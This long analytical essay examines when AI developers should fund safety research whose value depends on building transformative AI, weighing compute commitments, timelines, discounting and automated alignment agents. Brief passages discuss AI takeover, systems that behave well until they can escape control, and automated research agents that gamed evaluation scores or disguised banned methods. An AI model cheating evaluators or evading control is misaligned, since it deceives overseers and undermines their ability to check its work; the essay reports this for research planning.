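A developer that can't pay for its chips is unlikely to build transformative AI. Forlini puts Anthropic's commitments to buy compute and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion, lower than Mowshowitz's figure. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and Kahn notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that the commitments would put heavy pressure on the company's profits if demand slowed.

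Revenue can therefore make success-dependent research more valuable by raising p. If a better product raised p from 20 to 21 percent, the expected value of the control project in the earlier example would rise from $2 billion to $2.1 billion. In this sense product work and success-dependent research are *complements*, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable.

The research and the product still compete for chips. Moving chips from the research to the product raises pV only if p rises by a larger percentage than V falls. If the move reduces the research's value by 5 percent, p has to rise from 20 percent to more than 21.05 percent.

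This sum leaves out the product's profits and the value of success itself. A company that values success at $1 trillion gains $10 billion from each extra percentage point of p, which could easily outweigh any loss to the research. The rest of the world may gain much less, because if success means being first, most of the increase in p is matched by a drop in rivals' chances.

Whether extra revenue raises p depends on what the company is short of. A company with a few months' cash left needs sales. Anthropic already had plenty of cash before its listing, and by Mowshowitz's count its cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026. It therefore probably has a greater shortage of chips than of money. Giving more chips to customers could lower its p for a while by slowing capability research.

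Revenue can also come from sources other than technical progress. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argues that OpenAI's main advantage is now the habits of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Those habits could keep the company in business, but they aren't enough to produce transformative AI.

The code red may have helped OpenAI. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026, even though its revenue grew 45 percent in three months. But too much else had changed by then to say how much the code red contributed.

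Products also give researchers feedback. Chen argued that deployment makes OpenAI's research faster and more rigorous. Users give AI agents strange tasks and find mistakes that researchers wouldn't have thought to test for. Gan's model assumes that half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated compute, partly because laboratories learn from the models they deploy, but nobody has measured the true share.

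Customer feedback is more useful for success-dependent research if future systems fail in the same ways as today's. A monitoring tool that catches careless coding agents will probably help with careless agents later. It may not help with a system that behaves well until it has a real chance to escape control, because customers would have no failures to report before then.

Some safety work also helps sell products. The investment firm InterCapital lists Anthropic's published safety research among the reasons regulated industries might choose Claude, and estimates that about 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that doesn't leak its customers' data, but much less reason to pay for a way to supervise a system that doesn't exist. Sales therefore mostly support the safety work whose value depends least on the developer's success.

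Even when a product push helps the company grow, the research benefits only if it gets part of the growth. Suppose a project on controlling future systems uses 5 of a company's 100 units of compute. A product push cuts its share to 4 percent but doubles the company's compute within a year, so the project ends up with 8 units. If executives cut the share to 2 percent instead, the project ends up with 4 units, fewer than it started with. The case for product focus is therefore strongest when the company sets a date for the push to end and commits to what the research gets afterwards. The research must also still have time to finish before it's needed.

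### What could a company measure instead?

One remedy is to redesign jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, each task should be one person's responsibility, and employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with stronger incentives for the first. Employers should also restrict outside activities most when a worker's main tasks are hard to measure. An AI company could follow this advice by giving research that pays off only if the company succeeds to people on fixed pay, and by not letting product managers borrow them during product emergencies.

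Separating research from product work conflicts with the earlier argument for mixed teams, which have results to show at every review. Product bonuses are less likely to draw a separate team away from its research, but executives can close that team more easily, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. Separation makes sense mainly if the team's budget is secure. A team that has to defend its budget every quarter may be better off doing some product work.

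Executives and boards will still want to know whether the research is getting resources and making progress. The table lists six measures they could ask for, though people could game all of them.

| What to report | How people could game it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute that success-dependent projects used | Relabel product safety or capability work | Outsiders check a random sample of projects |
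| Share of requested compute that executives granted, compared with other teams | Teams ask for too much, or executives discourage requests | Compare requests with later use, and survey the researchers |
| Milestones reached on time | Teams choose easy milestones | Outsiders rate the difficulty before work starts |
| Results on a stand-in test, such as a weak model supervising a stronger one | Teams tune their method to the test | Keep some tests secret and replace them often |
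| Time needed to put a method into use in a drill | Teams rehearse the drill | Hold drills without warning |
| Share of projects that reach their planned end | Managers keep bad projects alive or plan only short ones | Report separately the projects that outside reviewers advised stopping |

The first measure is probably the most useful and the easiest to fake. A company that reports using 6 percent of its research compute for success-dependent work can raise the figure to 8 percent by relabelling a product-monitoring project that uses 2 percent. Anthropic, for one, would need new records to report the figure, because it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to its filing, as quoted by Gan.

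Auditors could ask whether the company would fund each project if it never expected to build transformative AI. If it would, the project shouldn't count as success-dependent. Auditors wouldn't need to check every project. If a company has mislabelled 20 of 100 projects, an auditor who picks ten at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one mislabelled project.

The second measure should count compute granted rather than requests approved. An executive who approves every request but grants only a tenth of the compute requested has a perfect approval rate, yet the researchers may still be unable to finish their experiments. OpenAI's researchers complained that some grants were too small to test their ideas.

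A company should be wary of paying bonuses for any of these measures, because people would then neglect whatever the measures miss. It would do better to report several of them to its board and pay the researchers a fixed salary.

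## How do beliefs about timing change its value?

A board can have good measures of this research and still reject it because of timing. The research won't be finished if the company builds transformative AI very soon, and discounting will shrink the payoff to very little if success takes a long time. Both objections are sound, but a manager who switches between them as convenient can reject almost any project.

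### Too soon or too late

Suppose a project takes three years. If the developer succeeds, there is a 30 percent chance that it does so in year 2, a 40 percent chance of year 5 and a 30 percent chance of year 12. The research is then ready in 70 percent of successes. V here is what the finished research is worth on the day of success, so the company still has to discount it. At 20 percent a year, a dollar in year 5 is worth about 40 cents today, and a dollar in year 12 about 11 cents:

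(0.3 × 0) + (0.4 × 0.40) + (0.3 × 0.11) ≈ 0.19

So timing alone removes about four-fifths of V. If V is $10 billion and p is 20 percent, the project is worth about $390 million. That still exceeds a cost of $100 million, but the p needed to break even has risen from 1 percent to about 5 percent.

Most of the remaining value comes from year 5. Year 12 adds little, even though the research is certain to be ready by then. If the work had been finished by year 2, that date would have added more than the other two combined. Finishing the project in two years instead of three would therefore double its value, adding over $400 million, while halving its cost would save only $50 million.

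Unfinished work may also have value. Two years in, the team might have a tool that works on smaller models, or at least know which ideas fail. A developer with a long enough lead could also delay its launch until the results arrive. The table shows how much of V remains, depending on the discount rate and what the research is worth if success comes in year 2.

| Worth of the unfinished research | No discount | 9% a year | 20% a year |
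|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 37% | 19% |
| A quarter of V | 78% | 43% | 25% |
| Half of V | 85% | 49% | 30% |

The discount rate matters more here than the state of the unfinished work. If the company has already multiplied by p, a rate of 20 percent probably also involves double discounting. The 9 percent column, which uses the cost of capital from the earlier budget example, is a better guide for a profit-seeking company. An organisation that cares about the outcome itself might use an even lower rate.

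### Do some dates matter more than others?

The same effort may also do more good in some futures than in others. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, defines *leverage* as the difference an effort would make if a particular scenario came about. To decide what to work on, people should multiply leverage by the probability of the scenario, but the note covers only leverage.

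MacAskill and Taylor divide useful work into two kinds. Some of it lowers the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people. The rest makes the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Each kind depends on how well the other problem goes:

value of lowering takeover risk = cut in risk × value of a future without takeover

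value of improving the future = improvement × chance of avoiding takeover

For example, if a future without takeover is worth 100 and the risk of takeover is 20 percent, cutting that risk by one percentage point is worth 1. Raising the value of the future from 100 to 101 is worth only 0.8, because there is a 20 percent chance that a takeover prevents the gain.

The note compares three dates for AI that fully automates AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. If it arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds it first, in a world much like the present one. If it arrives in 2035, other companies or a government project may have overtaken them, and China might be ahead. If it arrives in 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead.

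To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, each of them multiplied four probabilities: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe strikes, that people with good enough values hold power, and that society doesn't go wrong in refining and combining those values. A score of 1 would mean all four were certain.

| Date | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
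|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16, which doesn't change the ranking.) Both prefer 2035. They worry more about extreme concentration of power if AI arrives early, and more about the influence of authoritarian governments if it arrives late. The 2035 future is worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as the 2027 one, so someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in 2035 would have more leverage in 2027 only if they could cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points then.

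MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policy people who can start immediately meet that test, because few others would be working on the problem in 2027 and there would be more risk to remove. They suggest funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because it's hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. Extra time would also let the field grow. If it grew 10 to 25 percent a year, the rate they report for the effective altruism community, its resources would grow two- to sixfold in eight years. For work on improving a future without takeover, they tentatively favour dates like 2045, mainly because a takeover is less likely by then.

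By this reasoning, a developer with a good alignment team should aim its work at the next few years, and could take a longer view in research on how to share the gains. But this reasoning rests on fragile estimates. MacAskill and Taylor acknowledge that they might easily have ranked the early future highest if they had made the estimates on a different day.

A developer also has to consider its own chance of success at each date, which for one of today's leaders probably falls over time. Suppose someone builds transformative AI in year 2, 5 or 12, with probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 percent, and the developer's chance of being among the leaders on those dates is 30, 20 and 15 percent. Multiplying each pair gives 6, 8 and 6 percent, which add up to a p of 20 percent. Given success, the three dates have probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 percent, as in the first example. Transformative AI tends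 to arrive earlier in the cases where this developer succeeds, so the developer should expect to have less time than a general forecast of AI would suggest.

### The case for betting on an early date

In the newsletter Multiplier, the blogger tlevin puts much more weight on early dates, drawing on two arguments from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The problem is neglected now, but world leaders and many others will probably work on it later. The near future is also easier to prepare for, because we have a good idea which companies, techniques and politicians will be involved.

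The post tests this on someone considering spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, which would make them 40 percent more effective each year from 2029 through 2036. Using rough figures from Greenblatt, the post puts 15 percent of the important decisions about AI before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. The student would miss the first 15 percent but gain the equivalent of 18 percent (40 percent of the 45 percent that fall in 2029–2036), so the degree is slightly better than going straight to work.

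The post then adjusts for leverage by counting work before 2029 three times as heavily and work after 2036 a third as heavily. After rescaling, the early period has 44 percent of the total weight and the years from 2029 to 2036 have 43 percent. The student now gives up 44 percentage points to gain about 17, and so should skip the degree.

The author admits that these multipliers may be totally wrong, because they were adapted from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. But any multiplier above 1.2 for the early years, far less than three, makes the degree a bad choice. The author considers a degree fairly flexible. Research aimed at a distant date is riskier than a degree, because researchers have to guess what AI and its developers will look like by then.

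Work aimed at an early date may also keep some of its value if that date passes. MacAskill and Taylor point out that it builds a community of researchers who can move on to other problems. But they warn that some of the work that would help most in 2040 has to start now.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, written in early 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates. He therefore thinks that picking an early or a late date is the wrong approach. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from the time of writing.

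Even forecasters known for predicting early dates have wide ranges. Ord reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work. But his median is 2030, and he gives a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 25 years.

Choosing a single date can badly distort estimates of what research is worth. In the example with a 20 percent discount rate, using the median date, year 5, would value the project at 40 percent of V, and using the average date, a little after year 6, would value it at 32 percent. Both estimates are far above the correct 19 percent because they leave out the chance that the research comes too late. A manager who plans only for year 2 would value the project at zero, which is too low.

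Ord once decided against writing another book because transformative AI might arrive before the book had any effect. A book takes about five years to make a difference, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five. The book therefore keeps about 80 percent of its expected value, before allowing for the possibility that work done now may count for more. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, it would remain their best option about half the time once they accounted for AI's arrival.

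Ord still thinks governments, academics and civil society should prepare for early arrival much more than they do, because that is when they would be least ready. But specialists in AI risk may already focus on it too much, so that as a group they do too little work that needs five years or more, such as founding a research field.

If success followed Ord's dates, a three-year project starting today would finish in time in 80 to 90 percent of the cases where developers succeed. On Greenblatt's forecast, which gives a 25 percent chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50 percent chance by March 2031, the share is between 50 and 75 percent. The forecasters mean somewhat different things by advanced AI, but the comparison suggests that their disagreement changes the chance of finishing in time by less than a factor of two, which is small compared with the uncertainty about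 whether the research works. The discount rate is a bigger concern for someone who accepts Ord's dates, since discounting at 20 percent a year leaves only 11 percent of the value of a payoff that arrives in 12 years.

Both forecasts also predate some important evidence. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) says that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, based on figures the company released in September. Claude did none of the measured work entirely without people. In November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

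Suppose news like this changes the probabilities for years 2, 5 and 12 to 50, 30 and 20 percent. The value of the three-year project then falls from 19 to 14 percent of V. But if the same news raises p from 20 percent to above 27, the project becomes more valuable than it was before. Evidence that AI is speeding up can therefore raise or lower the value of slow research, depending on how much of the speed-up is this developer's own.

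### Methods that are ready at short notice

Google DeepMind responds to this uncertainty by preferring "anytime" safety methods, which developers can add quickly. Shah and colleagues also think that once AI automates research, progress could become so fast that developers have very little time to notice problems and react.

The next table uses the original dates to show how much better a three-year project would have to be to justify the wait, compared with a cruder method that takes less than two years. Two rows also apply the *Multiplier* weights, which count year 2 three times as heavily as year 5, and year 12 a third as heavily as year 5.

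| How the developer weighs the dates | Times better the slower method must be |
|---|---|
| By probability alone | 1.4 |
| With a 9% discount | 1.7 |
| With a 20% discount | 2.1 |
| With the leverage weights, no discount | 2.8 |
| With the leverage weights and a 20% discount | 4.6 |

A thorough method could easily be twice as good as a rough one, but it is unlikely to be five times as good. But a rough method might fail completely against the systems it's meant for, and then having it early wouldn't help. This is less likely if AI makes no large, sudden jumps in ability, as Shah and colleagues assume, because developers can then test a method on each generation of models and fix it before the next.

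If that assumption holds, a developer can get much of the benefit of a slow project if it delivers usable results along the way. At the 20 percent rate in the first table, early results worth half of V after two years raise the total from 19 to 30 percent. A developer should accept the slower route only if producing these early versions would reduce final quality by less than that gain. The assumption is weakest if AI starts improving itself very fast, which is also when a method that works at short notice would be most useful.

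### Does a developer act on its own dates?

AI developers, like researchers, have to commit years ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre. A company whose chip orders make sense only if success is likely and soon shouldn't reject research by assuming otherwise.

Anthropic's amended filing of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion is due within a year, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, and $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. In *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Tully (2026) found that Anthropic couldn't cancel about 70 percent of the $630 billion in deals detailed in the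 original filing. By contrast, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future business as of June, Kahn reports.

Amodei told Patel he had a roughly 50/50 hunch that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years, and was at least 95 percent sure it would arrive within ten. Patel asked why, then, Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. Amodei answered that revenue might follow the technology by a year or two, or conceivably five. He said that being off by only a year would destroy the company, because nothing could save it from bankruptcy if it bought $1 trillion of compute for a year in which it earned $800 billion.

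A rough calculation shows why a year matters so much. It ignores discounting, cash in the bank and every cost except compute. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at the third quarter's $17 billion, the company would take in $288 billion by the end of 2030, which is $163 billion less than it owes. Now suppose that success would lift revenue to $400 billion a year, a figure invented for the example. That is $332 billion a year more than now, so the chance of success that Anthropic needs to break even is:

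$163 billion / ($332 billion × years left until the end of 2030)

| Revenue jumps at the end of | Chance needed to cover the bill |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | 15% |
| September 2028 | 22% |
| September 2029 | 39% |
| September 2030 | Over 100%, so impossible |

If revenue followed the technology by two years, AI that arrived in September 2027 would belong in the 2029 row.

A company's research budget should reflect the same beliefs as its spending on chips. Suppose it justifies its chips by a 22 percent chance of success in two years, with revenue starting immediately afterward. A one-year safety project costs $100 million and would be worth $1 billion on the day of success. At a 9 percent discount rate, the project is worth about $185 million today, so the company should fund it. If it refuses, its managers are acting as if the chance of success were below 12 percent. They could reasonably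 refuse a three-year project, though, because it wouldn't be ready when success came.

Outsiders know far too little about any real company to run this test properly. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) covers a single week, in which safety work used about 6 percent of AI research compute and AI-driven research used about 12 percent. If safety kept the 4.4 percent of total compute estimated earlier, it would get about $20 billion of the $451.6 billion. Another $100 million might then add very little, even if p is high. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also says safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so a company could give safety a small share of its chips but a large share of its staff.

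The test's biggest weakness is that chips earn money even without transformative AI. Tully notes that Anthropic took in about two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025. If its revenue grew by 21 percent a year, less than half its growth in the third quarter alone, ordinary sales would cover the whole bill to the end of 2030, and the chips would be justified even with no chance of success.

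Growth of 21 percent would leave nothing for salaries or other costs. To keep earning two dollars for each dollar it spends on compute, Anthropic would have to grow by about 56 percent a year and reach annual revenue of around $450 billion by the end of 2030. It's unclear whether a company could earn that much from AI that hadn't transformed the economy. The commitments therefore suggest that Anthropic's leaders expect very useful AI soon, but we can't infer from them what value of p the company believes in.

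A company may also sensibly plan around different dates for different decisions. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic buys compute for a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. The cautious assumption when buying chips is that AI will pay off late, while the cautious assumption for safety research is that powerful AI will arrive early. A company could make both assumptions without being inconsistent, but it could not then justify rejecting safety work on the grounds that success is far away.

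Buying too little compute also has a cost. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. This spending was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the quarter's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, so revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.70.

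Anthropic could at least get the chips by paying more, but a company that starts its safety research too late can't buy three years of finished results, unless AI researchers can do the work much faster by then. Mistakes about demand can also hurt research directly. Amodei explained to Patel that a company decides how much compute to buy, but customers largely determine how much of it is left for research. If sales exceed the forecast, less compute is left for research, and a success-dependent project could lose its chips.

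The test could be much more informative inside a company. The finance team must already have a forecast behind each large order, with dates and some idea of the odds. The company could give that forecast to the people who estimate the value of research and require them to either use the same dates and odds or explain in writing why they didn't. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in outside evaluators with access to internal data to monitor measures such as how it allocates compute. They could also ask to see the forecast behind the chip orders.

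## Can the work wait until success is close?

A company that believes its own forecasts could still delay the research. If it never gets close to building transformative AI, it keeps the money. If it does get close, it will know what the system looks like and can design the research for it. AI may also do the work faster and more cheaply in two years than people can today.

To compare the two plans, suppose the project costs c whether it starts now or late, and that a developer that waits will learn whether it is going to succeed before it has to pay. If the developer succeeds, research that started now is worth V_now, and research that started late is worth V_late. Starting now is worth pV_now − c. Waiting is worth p(V_late − c), because the developer pays only if success is close. Starting now is therefore better if:

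p × (V_now − V_late) > (1 − p) × c

The left side is the average loss from being late, and the right side is the average saving from not paying for research that turns out to be useless. The table applies the rule to the $100 million control project, which is worth $10 billion if it starts now and the developer succeeds.

| Chance of success | Loss from lateness that justifies starting now | For the control project | As a share of its value |
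|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 19 times the cost | $1.9 billion | 19% |
| 20% | Over 4 times the cost | $400 million | 4% |
| 50% | Over the cost | $100 million | 1% |
| 80% | Over a quarter of the cost | $25 million | 0.25% |

Cheaper research later changes the answer less when p is low. Suppose AI makes the late research free. At p = 20 percent, the loss from lateness then has to exceed $500 million, instead of $400 million, to justify starting early. The change is small because a developer that waited already had an 80 percent chance of never paying for the research. At p = 80 percent, free research raises the threshold fivefold, from $25 million to $125 million.

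The information a developer gains by waiting can matter more than the money it saves. Suppose research that starts now has only a 50 percent chance of suiting the system the developer eventually builds, so V_now is $5 billion. Late research is sure to suit the system, but the team must hurry and gets only 60 percent of the full value, or $6 billion. Waiting is then better at any p. If the hurried team could get only 40 percent, the developer would lose $1 billion by waiting and should start now.

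### How much notice would there be?

Waiting fails when the research takes longer than the warning developers get before they succeed. A three-year project that starts when success is a year away won't finish in time unless somebody can speed it up. A developer that foresaw this wouldn't fund the late project, so waiting would mean never doing the research.

Nobody knows how long the warning will be. Let q be the chance that it is at least as long as the lead time, and assume that unfinished research is worthless. Waiting is worth pq(V − c), compared with pV − c for starting now. With p at 20 percent, the developer should delay the control project only if q is above about 96 percent. For a project with the same cost but a V of $1 billion, the threshold is only 56 percent.

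In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, write that AI-driven research could speed up AI progress "quickly and with limited warning". They cite OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its next generation on its own.

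A company that believes such dates may already have had its warning that success is close. A three-year project that starts in December 2026 would finish 21 months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. That target may slip, though, and an automated researcher wouldn't yet be transformative AI.

### What happened when governments didn't wait?

The closest tested precedent comes from 2020, when governments had to decide whether to pay for vaccine factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Drug companies normally wait for trial results before building factories. *Expanding Capacity for Vaccines Against Covid-19 and Future Pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the harm from waiting with a simple example. Suppose a pandemic does $1 trillion of harm a month, and the trials and factory construction each take three months. If companies build during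 the trials, vaccination starts three months sooner, which avoids $3 trillion of harm. A more detailed model gave nearly the same figure.

Most of the vaccine factories would probably be useless. The economists gave even the most promising candidate less than a 29 percent chance of working. Their plan for the United States, as of August 2020, covered 27 candidates, with capacity for 462 million courses a month. They expected only 98 million of those, about a fifth, to come from vaccines that worked.

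That is close to the 20 percent chance of success in the AI example, so the loss from lateness again has to exceed four times the cost. In the economists' model, capacity for one course a year costs about $10, so the loss has to exceed $40. They estimated that having that capacity three months earlier was worth about $1,000 to the world. Building early was an easy decision for the world, but not for a company that would get $6 to $40 per course whenever it delivered.

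Governments built vaccine capacity early, but on a smaller scale than the economists advised. The United States spent $18 billion on six candidates, less than a third of the recommended amount. In *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021), Ahuja, Athey and colleagues estimated when vaccination would finish under three plans.

| | No early capacity | What governments did | What the model recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
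| United States | October 2021 | July 2021 | March 2021 |
| World | September 2022 | June 2022 | October 2021 |

By these estimates, building early gained three months, worth about $390 billion to the United States and $1.6 trillion to the world. These were forecasts from early 2021, and the global one was too optimistic. By June 2022, only 13 percent of people in low-income countries had completed a first course.

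The cost of the failures is harder to find, because few people compile what companies and governments invested in candidates that didn't work. The Congressional Research Service's *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021) lists American vaccine contracts worth about $18.2 billion as of March 2021. Only $38 million of that was for a Merck candidate that had already failed. Another $4.9 billion was for vaccines from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi that US regulators hadn't authorised, though the first two had done well in trials. Fewer candidates had failed than Ahuja and colleagues expected. They acknowledge that this may have been luck, or that they may have set the odds of success too low.

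Novavax also shows that a good product can lose sales by arriving late. It got $1.6 billion from the US government in July 2020 but took much longer than its rivals to reach the market. By August 2022 there was a glut of vaccines, and the international vaccine programme COVAX had backed out of an order for 350 million Novavax doses, according to Fortune (2022).

Spending a lot of money at the last minute doesn't fully make up for a late start. *Incentives for accelerating the production of Covid-19 vaccines* (Gros and Gros, 2021) points out that expanding production has adjustment costs, so companies do it gradually. Research teams have a similar problem, since a team that doubles in a month spends much of the next few months training its new members.

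### Where does the comparison break down?

Ahuja and colleagues say that it's harder to estimate the cost of research than of a factory, and harder to judge which research deserves funding. Engineers know how to build a factory, and a buyer can check that it exists. Starting a vaccine factory early reliably gains about three months, whereas starting research into superhuman systems early might gain three years or produce a method that nobody ever uses.

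Governments could also spread their funding across several vaccines. One that worked would repay the cost of many that didn't, whichever company made it. But a developer's success-dependent projects all require the same success.

Waiting is also riskier for AI safety than it was for vaccines, because a late result can lose nearly all its value. A vaccine that arrives three months late still saves lives from then on. A method for controlling an AI system may be worth nearly its full value if it arrives the day before the system escapes control, and almost nothing if it arrives three months after. Vaccine trials also end with a result that everybody is watching for, whereas no single test will show an AI developer that success is a year away.

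### Can AI do the research later?

The case for waiting has become much stronger in 2026, because AI agents can now do some alignment research very cheaply. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's best possible performance each method closed. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in seven days. After five more days, the agents had closed 97 percent, at a cost of about $18,000.

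The agents' best method transferred well to maths problems and less well to coding. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its real training systems, the method produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic notes that it tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method. It also found that agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they work with.

By August the agents were handling a wider range of problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had them work on ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. Each agent would propose a training method, try it on a small model for about half an hour, and get a score from a separate evaluator. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about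 $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. The comparison favours the agents because they could keep refining their methods, while the 28 human researchers each had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours fixing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its fixes closed 65 percent of the measured safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. That is close to what a developer would want from AI near success, when each model has to help align the next.

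But people had chosen the failures and the tests. A later version of the paper has a narrower title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), and warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Much success-dependent research is open-ended and hard to supervise. A failure that appears only in stronger models has no benchmark yet, so the agents would have no score to improve.

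Choosing what to work on may also be harder to automate than doing the work. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* covers a test in which models were shown a research session up to the point just before a human took a wrong turn. Claude Mythos Preview picked a better next step 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for a model tested in November 2025. Anthropic said the model still hadn't shown that it could judge which problems matter most. These results are several months old, so a developer deciding today should assume that AI will get better at choosing what to work on too.

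### Which parts stay slow?

Even very fast AI can't speed up every part of a project. Suppose a 36-month project consists of 24 months of thinking, coding and analysis, which AI can speed up, and 12 months of experiments and negotiations, which it can't.

| How much AI speeds up the first part | Time to finish the project |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 36 months |
| 3 times | 20 months |
| 10 times | About 14 months |
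| 100 times | Just over 12 months |

A developer with less than a year's warning can't finish this project, however good its AI is, so the eight months in Clymer's plan for Magma wouldn't be enough.

Long experiments are the clearest example. The agents in the August study could try so many methods because each took only half an hour to train. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI system has been working for days, and that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability. Suppose an agent tries 30 methods one after another, learning from each. The training takes 15 hours if each method needs half an hour, but 90 days if each needs three days. With more chips the agent could run all 30 at once, but then it couldn't use the first result to improve the second method.

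Long experiments also need more compute. The August study covered 1,601 methods and used about 800 chip-hours of training. If each method needed 100 chips for three days, the total would be 11.5 million chip-hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the cost would rise from $2,400 to about $35 million. A developer near success could afford that, but its capability teams would want the same chips to stay ahead. Gan's model of a laboratory also supports using compute for safety research early.

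*Agreed standards* for launching a superhuman system would take time, even though AI could draft one in an afternoon. Companies and governments would still have to accept it, test the equipment for checking compliance, and decide what to do about anyone who refused.

Trust in the AI's own results may be the hardest part to speed up. If a person needed a day to check each of the 1,601 methods, the full set would take more than six working years. Automatic checks help when there is a clear score. In the August study, monitoring caught cheating in 2.4 percent of the agents' attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, but some tried to disguise banned methods.

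*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research has no such score. Researchers often have to judge what a result implies about a future system, and human approval doesn't show that the judgment is right. AI agents could then make the same mistake across many results without anybody noticing, and a developer that relied on those results could deploy a misaligned system. The paper considers two remedies, both of which are unsolved research problems. Developers could train agents on tasks that people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't, or they could break hard tasks into parts that are easier to check.

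A developer that plans to have AI do its alignment research first needs a way to check that research. Work on finding one is a poor choice to postpone, because AI can't safely take over that work until people have made good progress on it.

### Could early work give AI something to carry on?

Some alignment researchers see early work as preparing a research agenda for AI to carry out. On this view, a ten-year research programme can be worth starting even if transformative AI is three years away. People would spend those three years defining the problem, finding out which ideas fail and building tests, and AI agents would then do the remaining seven years' work in months. Unfinished research would therefore keep far more of its value than if only people could finish it.

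The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In the April experiment, the agents did much better when each had a different starting point, even a vague one, but a detailed workflow hurt their performance. In the August study, Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs that began from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

However, the agents in both groups had read the human literature first. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods followed an approach from a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in a test on flattery, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap, down from 29 percent, though this was a single run. So early research may help AI even when no person tells it what to do next. Human directions may also matter more on problems that have no score, where agents can't find out by trial and error which ideas are good.

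One objection is that a developer may never assign its AI agents to the agenda. Executives who turned down a team's requests for chips when people were doing the research might also turn them down when AI is doing it. Suppose an agenda costs $100 million to prepare and would be worth $4 billion if the developer succeeded and had its AI finish the work. With p at 20 percent, the agenda breaks even at a 12.5 percent chance that the developer assigns the agents. That threshold is fairly low, but the chance might be even lower for a team whose leaders have never taken its research seriously.

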